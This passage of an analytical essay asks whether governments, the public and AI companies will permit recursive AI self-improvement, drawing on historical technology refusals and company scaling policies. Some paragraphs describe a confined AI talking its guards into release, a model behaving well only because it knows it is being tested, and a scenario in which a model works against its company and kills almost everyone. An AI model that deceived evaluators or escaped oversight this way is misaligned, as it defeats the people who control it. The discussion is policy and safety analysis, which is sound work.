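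These escape routes relied on the project being small and portable. Yudkowsky soon marked much of the plan obsolete, partly because he had come to think a private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources. That technical guess mattered politically because a small team needs few suppliers and attracts little attention. Frontier developers in 2026 instead depended on huge data centres, which are hard to hide or move abroad.

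In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky acknowledged that any project depends on its funders and on outsiders who choose not to interfere. He still thought that people could not stop change, only choose between changes, and he used a numerical example to show the danger of trying to stop it. One policy carries a 20% risk of permanent catastrophe, while another offers a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk. The second policy's total risk is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, but people who find all such risks equally unacceptable may still prefer it.

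The comparison depends heavily on the numbers. To match the 20% policy, an attempt to stop the technology must succeed about 78% of the time if failure leads to a 90% risk, but only 33% of the time if failure leads to a 30% risk. Yudkowsky meant his figures as an illustration and did not estimate either quantity.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people had to agree. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place, a majoritarian strategy needs, say, most of a legislature, and a unanimous strategy fails if even a few people defect. He classed speeding up a technology as local and slowing one down as majoritarian, which can work for those who have decades to build a movement. Halting a technology tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. He wrote that raising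 $100 million would be hard, but vastly easier than achieving a global political change.

How many people have to agree depends on how much damage one defector can do. If safe AI systems can contain the few unsafe ones, a law that binds most developers may be enough. If the first system to cross some threshold of self-improvement decides the outcome, good behaviour by everyone else does not help. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely and planned for the second case, so he favoured a local strategy of building a safe AI first. He did expect regulators to obstruct one technology, the enhancement of human intelligence. He feared they would not approve the experiments, and he gave this as one reason not to wait for enhanced humans to solve the problem.

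Others at his institute also expected refusal to fail. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it brings. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described an intelligence explosion as an outcome that many paths lead to, with momentum building along the way.

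In 2023, however, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the kind of strategy he had once considered impossible. He had lost confidence in the alternative because he no longer expected anyone to learn how to make such a system safe in time.

### Bostrom on governments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected governments to be more active. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects, but he thought they would probably start once prestigious scientists commonly believed there was a substantial chance of imminent superintelligence. A government could then nationalise any project that got far enough. Carrigan (2023) quotes this passage in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* and, as the title suggests, thinks it expects too much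 of governments.

By late 2026 events had favoured Carrigan. Amodei and others were warning publicly about self-improvement, yet the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves. This doesn't cleanly test Bostrom's prediction, which depended on a common belief among scientists that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, whose combined estimate was 2047, did not hold. Agencies could also be monitoring developers in secret.

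Bostrom's account leaves institutions little time to grant or refuse permission if progress is fast. He called the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence a takeoff, and distinguished slow takeoffs that last decades, moderate ones that last months or years, and fast ones that last days or less. A legislature can respond to a slow takeoff and perhaps to a moderate one, but any permission for a fast one has to come beforehand. Brundage's review of the book describes Bostrom's argument that one project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals globally. If that happened, nobody could enforce a decision to refuse the project permission.

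### Forecasts that include institutions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expected the state to step in. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Vast numbers of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He predicted that the US government would be running some kind of national project by 2027 or 2028, rather than leaving this to a start-up.

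This makes the state a sponsor of the self-improvement loop. A government that believes it is in a race has little reason to refuse permission, and it can weaken other people's power to refuse. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to relax the environmental and permitting rules that hold up power supplies for data centres. He allowed for some delay, since a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that a careful project could slow its AI's ascent, but only for a short time relative to its lead over less careful projects.

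*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, has two endings, which depend on whether an AI company is allowed to keep using its newest model. The fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next and keeps the best ones to itself, so the public only knows about older systems. By September 2027 its AI research is running at about 50 times the human pace. In October a leaked memo reveals that the newest model may be working against the company, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. If the committee continues, the AI eventually kills almost everyone, and if it slows down, people keep control.

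In this scenario, a handful of people make the decision, and only after AI has taken over most of the research. Protesters march in Washington almost a year earlier, but the company doesn't need their agreement to use its own models. A rule on internal deployment would have brought the decision forward by months. The scenario's two endings begin from the same technical situation, so knowing only when a capability will arrive is of little help in predicting what happens next.

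Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to slow AI without any single decision to stop it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing methods, building products and adopting those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption can take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators demand evidence where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but outside researchers found it missed about two thirds of cases.

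This reasoning applies better to hospitals than to AI companies. A developer that uses its own model for research is both the seller and the customer. Its staff know the tool well, and in most cases no regulator has to approve its use. Claude went from writing little of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it in about 15 months, far faster than the adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But they also argue that AI needs feedback from real use to improve at many jobs, so slow adoption outside a company can hold back development inside it. That argument is convincing for medicine, where a developer needs results from patients, but less so for making training code faster, which a company can test on its own chips.

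### Acceptance and isolation

Vinge and the early Yudkowsky came close to assuming that any technology that works will go ahead, whether society likes it or not. That is too simple, because several countries refused nuclear power or genetically modified crops even though both worked. Such refusals can delay a technology or confine it to some places, even if they don't stop it everywhere.

Other writers made the opposite mistake and assumed that builders would keep a dangerous system isolated until they understood it. According to Vinge, the engineer Eric Drexler thought that rules or physical confinement would let people examine a superhuman system's results safely. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter arrangement, in which AI systems would develop inside a simulated world cut off from ours. He doubted that anyone could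 make it completely leakproof, since people learn something from a system just by observing it.

Vinge thought it impractical to confine an AI. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would eventually give them helpful-sounding advice that led to his release. Yudkowsky tried a milder version of this in 2002 by playing a confined AI in two text conversations. Both times, the person playing the guard agreed to let him out. He did not publish the transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the guards.

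Developers did not need to be persuaded to give models access to the outside world. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT browse the web and run code. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 that July, so anyone who downloaded them could run the model beyond Meta's control. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. These releases show that access was normal long before anyone could say at what point a model becomes dangerous. They do not prove that the companies would connect a model they feared, because the companies did not consider these models dangerous in Vinge's sense. But developers have a practical reason to give access, since a model that can't reach files, tools or the internet is far less useful for research.

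Developers have sometimes chosen to delay releasing or deploying a model. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then published it in November. Like Anthropic's delay to internal deployment in 2026, the restriction was temporary, and the company could end it when it chose.

Bostrom anticipated this gradual loosening in *Superintelligence*. In one of his scenarios, earlier warnings turn out to be wrong, more capable systems prove safer in everyday use, and a growing industry depends on further progress. Researchers then test a new system in a closed environment and take its good behavior as a reason to release it, though a system that understood it was being tested might behave well for that reason alone. At each step the record so far seems to justify going ahead, so people proceed without ever deciding to ignore the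 danger.

### Dates that leave out refusal

Many published forecasts deliberately leave out the question of permission. The AI Impacts survey told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A law that halted large training runs would arguably be such a disruption. The survey's 2047 date is therefore an estimate of when machines could do every task if research continued, not of when they would be allowed to.

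The AI Futures Project makes its updated dates conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) forecasts self-improvement if there is no effective regulation. Chalmers argues that superhuman AI will come "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of desire to build such systems, and active prevention.

These conditions are reasonable, because someone who understands AI models may have no special insight into legislatures. But they are easy to lose when others repeat the date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a system capable of full RSI will exist by 2029, and a 60% chance that a developer would then have permission to run it. The chance of a running loop by 2029 is

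0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

or 30%. In another 20% of cases the system exists but nobody may use it this way, and in the remaining 50% the system does not exist yet.

The multiplication is correct only if the 60% applies to the cases in which capability has arrived. It goes wrong if the figure is a general estimate of how permissive institutions will be in 2029 and the two things are connected. They could be connected in either direction. Loose rules might be the reason capability arrived early, in which case permission is more likely where the system exists. Or the system might frighten people into refusing. In each row of this table, the overall chance of permission is still 60%:

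| | Permission if capability arrives by 2029 | Permission if it does not | Loop running by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Loose rules bring capability sooner | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Capability causes alarm | 40% | 80% | 20% |

The answer could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how the two events are connected, so separate forecasts of each can't settle it. Forecasters also have to ask what institutions would do if the system already existed.

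Institutions can also act earlier and change the chance of capability. If the 50% estimate is conditional on no slowdown, it is too high for anyone who thinks a slowdown is possible. Suppose there is a one in four chance that governments restrict development before 2029, and that this would cut the chance of capability by then to 20%. The overall chance of capability is then 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 42.5%. If the chance of permission is still 60%, the chance of a running loop falls to 25.5%. It would be lower still if governments that restricted development were also more likely to forbid the loop.

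The 60% also depends on whose permission counts, because only one developer has to go ahead for a loop to run. If three developers have capable systems and each independently has a 74% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that each company will hold back and still expect the loop to run.

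## Earlier technologies that worked before they were accepted

Forecasts could leave out permission with little harm if technologies were nearly always permitted once they worked. Permission has sometimes followed quickly, but in other cases regulators, neighbours or the researchers themselves withheld it for years. This section covers six cases: nuclear power in the United States, genetically modified crops in the European Union, driverless taxis, recombinant DNA, a balloon experiment in the stratosphere, and the first gene-edited babies. Each account covers what had already worked, who predicted acceptance and in what numbers, who withheld consent, what means they used, and how long the refusal lasted.

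### Nuclear power in the United States

By the early 1960s it was clear that a reactor could generate electricity, since the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania had reached full power in December 1957. Utilities ordered an average of 23 nuclear generating units a year from 1965 to 1973, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's 1994 article *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, kept raising its forecasts. In 1962 it expected 40 gigawatts of capacity by 1980. (A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt.) The range was 60 to 90 gigawatts in 1964, 80 to 110 in 1966 and 120 to 170 in May 1967, the magazine Resources reported at the time. US reactors had about 52 gigawatts of capacity in 1980. The 1962 forecast was the closest, and each later one, made while many orders were coming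 in, was further off.

The AEC's forecasts for 2000 were much worse. In 1972 it expected between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts, but in 1994 the country had 99, and almost nothing was still under construction. Officials noticed the trend turning. Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded that the government cut its low forecast for 2000 from 850 to 625 gigawatts in 1975, which was still about six times too high.

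Several groups withheld consent for nuclear power, few of them through an outright ban. After accidents at Browns Ferry in 1975 and Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed stricter safety rules. Largely because of such rules, the average plant's staff grew from 150 people in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990. State commissions stopped guaranteeing that utilities could recover construction costs from their customers. Californians voted to close the Rancho Seco plant in 1989. The same year, Nevada's legislature outlawed the storage of highly radioactive waste in the state. A federal court overruled the governor's attempt to block permits for studying the site of the national waste repository, but the repository's planned opening still slipped from 1998 to 2010.

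Nuclear power was stalling before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the timing doesn't fit the view that the public stopped it. By 1994 utilities had not finished any reactor ordered after 1973. Costs were already rising before the accident. Plants begun in 1976 and 1977 cost 3.4 times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those begun a decade earlier. Some of that increase came from safety rules, and some came from building ever larger plants before anyone had much experience with small ones. The early prices had also been misleading. General Electric admitted in its 1966 annual report that deals made to win customers for the new technology were still hurting its earnings.

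Electricity use also grew more slowly than anyone had planned for. It rose 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, but only 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. Over the 28 years from 1972 to 2000, the two rates give very different totals:

1.083²⁸ ≈ 9.3 and 1.029²⁸ ≈ 2.2

If the AEC assumed that the old rate would continue, slower growth alone would cut the capacity needed to about a quarter of the forecast (2.2 ÷ 9.3), from 825 gigawatts to roughly 200. That is about twice what the country had. On this rough estimate, weak demand accounts for a factor of four in the shortfall, and everything else, including refusal, for a factor of two. These causes overlap, however, because expensive power was one reason people used less of it. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear plant cancellations*, a study of projects abandoned up to 1982, likewise lists demand, finance and regulation together as causes.

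The trade magazine POWER reported that by 1983 US utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 nuclear units, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered. They placed no new orders for about thirty years after 1978. Most reactors that already had permission went ahead, however. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, 47 reactors, all approved before 1977, started up in the late 1970s and 1980s and more than doubled the country's nuclear capacity. In 2024 nuclear plants still supplied about 18% of US electricity. Any refusal of nuclear power limited its growth but left existing plants running.

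### Modified crops in the European Union

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, for example to make a plant resist insects or survive weedkiller. By the late 1990s, farmers in North America were growing them commercially, and the EU had a procedure for approving them. The EU approved nine varieties between 1994 and 1998, according to the Global Farmer Network, a pro-GM advocacy group. In February 1997, Austria banned a type of maize the EU had already approved. Five other countries imposed their own bans over the next three years, and the EU didn't challenge Austria's.

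EU approvals of GM products stopped after October 1998, although no law required this. An application needed broad support from the member governments, a minority of them could prevent that, and the European Commission chose not to push applications through. In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced they would suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. *Dispute Settlement*, a chronology from Canada's side of the later trade case, lists 12 stalled applications, six of them for varieties of canola that Canadian farmers were already growing.

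The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. That May, the EU's health commissioner, David Byrne, predicted that the moratorium would "be history" by the time a panel heard the case, according to Times Higher Education (2003). The next day the trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, spoke of a "so-called 'moratorium'". Just before the panel ruled in 2006, the Commission was still calling the claim that a moratorium existed "self-evidently untrue", reported CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The panel found that a general de facto moratorium had been in effect when the WTO set the panel up in August 2003, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. It faulted the EU for undue delay and did not decide whether the crops were safe.

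Limited approvals had resumed by then, in May 2004, according to the trade publication FoodIngredientsFirst. The full halt had lasted five years and seven months, and Byrne's forecast was wrong by less than a year. Even after the moratorium ended, almost the only GM crop that EU farmers grew commercially for most of the next two decades was an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998. A 2015 law let each country opt out of growing approved crops, and 17 of the 28 members did so for their whole territory. Meanwhile, the EU imported large quantities of GM soybeans to feed its livestock.

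The difference between importing the crops and growing them is probably the most useful part of this case. Foreign exporters had money at stake in imports (US industry groups claimed to be losing $300 million a year) and could take their complaints to a court-like body. Few people with comparable influence were pressing for the right to plant the seeds in Austria. Rival countries' acceptance of the technology weakened resistance to imports but had much less effect on what governments let their own farmers plant.

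### Driverless taxis

In June 2022 Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, began charging for night-time rides in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. *GM Details Plan to Double its Revenue, Drive Even Higher Margins* (2021) had already put Cruise's potential revenue at $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. Jin (2022) reported for Reuters that in September 2022 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was aiming for $1 billion in revenue by 2025 and said the technology was "no longer the main bottleneck". Cruise then had at most 70 driverless cars operating at once in the city.

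On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two main grounds, that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED, a local broadcaster, reported that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver. It voluntarily took its driverless cars off the road elsewhere.

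Cruise never recovered from the suspension, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on the company since 2016, according to Fortune (2024). General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) cites the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and does not mention permits. But losing more than a year to the suspension makes both of those problems worse, so it may still have contributed to the decision.

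The refusal applied only to Cruise, and its rival Waymo kept operating. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in the spring of 2026, doubling about every six and a half months, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from state data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026. A month earlier, the state had approved Waymo's expansion from five counties to 18. So less than three years after shutting Cruise down, California supplied most of Waymo's business. By then, Waymo's limits in the state had more to do with operations and demand than with regulators. The company had halted its own freeway driving for more than two months, and nearly half the miles its cars drove that summer were without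 a rider.

Elsewhere, governments still withheld permission. New York City kept Waymo out because of opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). After pressure from labour groups, including a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers, the governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the Boston Globe). In Washington, DC, where Waymo had tested with human drivers for more than two years, a council committee rejected a bill in November 2026 that would have allowed 200 cars per company from 2028. Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* quotes the mayor-elect as saying that the city could not be "a guinea pig".

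Safety data did not settle whether robotaxis should be allowed. *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, an opinion piece by Ibrahim in favour of the cars, cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than with human drivers. One member who voted no in Washington said that he supported driverless cars but worried about existing jobs. Better crash statistics do not address that worry, which may become more pressing if safer cars spread faster.

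### Three cases from research

The remaining cases involve research with no product on sale, which makes them more like the work inside an AI company.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria would copy such DNA as they multiplied. Some biologists feared that a modified bacterium could escape and spread a toxin or a cancer-causing gene. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments and calling for an international meeting early the next year to decide how to proceed. They did not predict when the work would be accepted. At the meeting, held in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about 140 attendees agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that depended on the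 risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to live outside them.

The voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA research had lasted seven months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such research, made the precautions a condition of its grants. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT, then allowed it under local rules in early 1977 after a panel of residents studied it. No one had reported harm, so NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially within three years and again in the early 1980s. Regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982.

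Compliance with the rule, which the field had largely written for itself, was good but imperfect. In 1977 the race to clone the rat insulin gene led a team at the University of California, San Francisco, to use carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Outsiders learned of the breach months later.

SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, was a Harvard project on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet with reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Frank Keutsch and David Keith planned to release up to about two kilograms of a substance such as chalk dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. The balloons and instruments worked, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had shown that particles in the stratosphere cool the Earth, but nobody had shown that the method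 itself worked.

In 2017 the team hoped to fly the following year. By 2021 it had scaled the first flight back to a test of the equipment in northern Sweden, with no particles released. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected, as did Swedish environmental groups. They had no legal veto, but an advisory committee appointed by Harvard recommended waiting for public consultation, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, cancelled the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without a single flight.

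People objected mostly to where the research might lead, since two kilograms of chalk would harm nobody. Their objections also stopped only those who were willing to ask for approval. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking. Mexico announced a ban on such experiments only after the company had publicised the launches.

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He told the Associated Press that society would decide what to do next. Other laboratories had already edited human embryos without starting a pregnancy, but nobody had shown that starting one was safe, and his edits did not exactly reproduce the natural mutation he was imitating. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what he did, and an international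 summit in 2015 had called such births irresponsible until there was good evidence of safety and broad public agreement.

In December 2019, a Chinese court found that He Jiankui had forged his ethical approval and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. By then, a third edited child had been born. The rules had not prevented any of the births, and several scientists in the United States who knew of his plans had not reported him. The punishment may still have discouraged others. China made starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo a crime in 2021, and no other team had announced such a pregnancy by the time He was released in April 2022.

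### The cases side by side

| Case | What had worked | Prediction | Who withheld consent | Lever | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Commercial reactors | AEC, 1972: at least 825 GW by 2000 (99 GW in 1994) | Regulators, states, voters; utilities because of cost | Safety rules, siting, cost recovery | About 30 years without new orders |
| GM crops in the EU | Commercial harvests in North America | Byrne, 2003: halt over before a WTO panel met | Member governments and the Commission | Leaving applications undecided | 5 years 7 months; far longer for most cultivation |
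| Driverless taxis | Paid rides without a driver | General Motors, 2021: $50 billion a year by 2030 | California, for Cruise; New York and Washington, for everyone | Permits, or no legal route to one | Cruise closed after 13 months; cities still refusing in late 2026 |
| Recombinant DNA | Copying joined DNA in bacteria | Berg and colleagues, 1974: a decision in early 1975 | The scientists, then NIH and one city | Voluntary pause, grant conditions | 7 months, then strict rules for about 3 years |
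| SCoPEx | Balloons and instruments only | The team, 2017: a flight in 2018 | Saami Council, campaigners, advisory committee | Launch company withdrew | For good |
| Gene-edited babies | Editing embryos in the laboratory | None with a date | Chinese authorities, scientific bodies | Guidelines, then prison | Did not prevent the births |

Modified crops, SCoPEx and the cities that kept out driverless taxis support the view that refusing permission holds a technology back. Each refusal lasted for years, and the cities kept out the taxis even though hundreds of thousands of people were already using them elsewhere. Recombinant DNA supports the opposite view, because the restrictions weakened as soon as the feared harm failed to appear and valuable products seemed possible. Waymo's growth and the EU's imports of modified soy also support it. He Jiankui's experiment shows that one person can ignore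 a prohibition, although that is different from building an industry in defiance of one. Nuclear power is probably the example people use most, but it is the hardest to assign to either side, because cost and demand would have held it back anyway.

### What carries over to a training loop

All six technologies depended on something other people controlled. A reactor needs a site and a place for its waste, a crop needs a field, and a taxi needs a road. He Jiankui needed patients, and SCoPEx needed a launch company. A self-improvement loop also needs chips and electricity, but once it has them it can run in a private data centre without depending on customers, who could refuse it. Residents can oppose building the data centre, but they have no say in what it computes once it is running.

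Driverless taxis have to operate where their riders are, so local refusals add up. When Washington refuses them, Waymo loses the riders there, and a permit in Dallas does not replace them. If one state forbids a self-improvement loop, however, the developer can run it in another and use the improved model almost anywhere. Local refusals may therefore only move the work, unless they cover nearly every place with enough computing power.

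European governments stopped modified crops by failing to approve them, and in Washington a 3–3 committee vote was enough to kill the bill. Delay and disagreement blocked the technology in both places because it was forbidden until approved. Internal deployment of an AI model is generally allowed by default, so a tied vote on a bill to restrict recursive self-improvement would let it continue. People who cite Europe's moratorium as evidence that societies can refuse AI should therefore ask whether AI is subject to an approval procedure that can be stalled.

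Secrecy weakens the comparison further. California learned about the Cruise collision because it happened on a public street, and even then the company did not give the state the full story. He Jiankui's experiment became known because he wanted credit for it. If a developer improved its models internally, there would be no injured pedestrian or gene-edited child as evidence, and the developer might have commercial reasons to say nothing.

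Recombinant DNA is the closest match in that the work took place in laboratories few outsiders understood, and the researchers themselves asked for the pause. But the biologists of 1974 had little to sell, and most of them depended on public grants with conditions attached. AI companies have investors and paying customers, and no single funder can set terms for all of them. The pause lasted seven months, which was a modest delay in the biology of the 1970s, but at the recent rate the length of task that AI can complete doubles nearly twice in that time.

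Some of the methods used to restrict earlier technologies would still work. Nuclear regulators made reactors unattractive without banning them, because each new safety rule added staff and cost. In October 2026, the Minneapolis council took up a similar proposal for taxis, which would require a paid human monitor in every driverless car. Waymo called this a de facto ban, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026), since removing the driver is the point of the business. A rule that a qualified person must understand and approve each change to a model's training would affect full RSI in the same way. It would barely affect a company where people already did this, but it would remove most of the speed that a fully automated loop offers. It would be harder to enforce than the Minneapolis proposal, because anyone can see whether there is a person in a car.

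### Famous refusals are a selected sample

Institutions refused about half the technologies in the table, but this doesn't mean they refuse about half of all working technologies. People remember nuclear power, modified crops and Asilomar because there was a fight or a pause. Histories of refusal rarely cover technologies that went from the laboratory into daily use without a dispute.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 technologies work, and institutions hold back 10 of them for more than five years. Writers discuss eight of those 10, because conflict makes a good story, but only six of the other 90. Eight of the 14 cases a reader sees were held back, so the rate appears to be 57% when it is 10%.

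The record can also mislead in the other direction, because a technology has to be tried before anyone can say that it works, and trying it takes permission. If funders and ethics boards had turned down another 20 ideas that would have worked, nobody would list them, and the true rate would be 30 out of 120, or 25%. SCoPEx nearly went unrecorded in this way, and it is famous mainly because its team announced its plans years in advance. Forecasts are also remembered selectively. People still quote the AEC's forecast of 1,500 gigawatts for 2000, but hardly anyone quotes its forecast of 40 gigawatts for 1980, which turned out to be too low.

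Historical cases are better evidence of how refusal works than of how often it happens. The Washington vote shows that a good safety record may not win over people who fear for their jobs, but hand-picked votes, however many, can't show how likely AI is to be refused. Estimating that would require following every item on a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. General Motors' 2021 plan is a small example of such a list. Besides Cruise, it included Super Cruise, a system for hands-free driving under the driver's supervision, and BrightDrop, a line of electric delivery vans that was supposed to bring in $5 billion by mid-decade. Super Cruise needed no driverless permit and was available on more than 20 models by the end of 2024. General Motors stopped making the vans in 2025 because too few people bought them.

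## Company rules: who inside a developer can stop the loop

A developer seldom needs anyone else's approval to use its own model for research, so the people best placed to refuse are inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules about when they should refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused or delayed work on frontier models several times during 2026, but as far as they have disclosed, never because a model had reached one of their thresholds for self-improvement.

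### Where each company sets its threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a company has to add safeguards or stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains one for automated AI R&D. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic also considers it crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is the likely cause.

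"Dramatic" here means double the usual pace. In Anthropic's example, compute normally grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling every researcher's output might not be enough to double the pace.

The baseline is the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress. In July Anthropic made clear that a steady overall pace does not count, even if only AI is keeping it steady. Suppose ideas become so hard to find that people alone would progress at 40% of the old rate, but AI makes them 2.5 times as fast. The overall pace would equal the old rate (0.4 × 2.5 = 1), so Anthropic would not have crossed its threshold, although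 60% of its progress would depend on AI. The threshold makes sense for detecting an explosion, but a company could hand most of its research to AI without crossing it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model is High if it helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it can do AI R&D without people. OpenAI would recognise this from either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Progress at three times the old pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed test.

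The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

### What crossing a threshold requires

OpenAI will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For self-improvement, a High rating mainly requires tighter security, and a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time of the update, points out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. The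 Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

Google plans to protect a model's weights more strictly at each higher level. It also reviews a safety case before release and before large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, and one of Google's corporate governance bodies judges whether the argument is good enough.

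Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated R&D, it plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of critical development work and have AI search them for problems, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, that a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, even if a hostile state steals them or its own chief executive misuses them. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone.

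Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

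If Anthropic concludes that a model used only inside the company poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can use the model in the meantime. At least 200 employees see each full risk report. Staff can report violations anonymously and have their objections heard, but none of them has a veto.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to contain a firmer promise. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect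 on 24 February.

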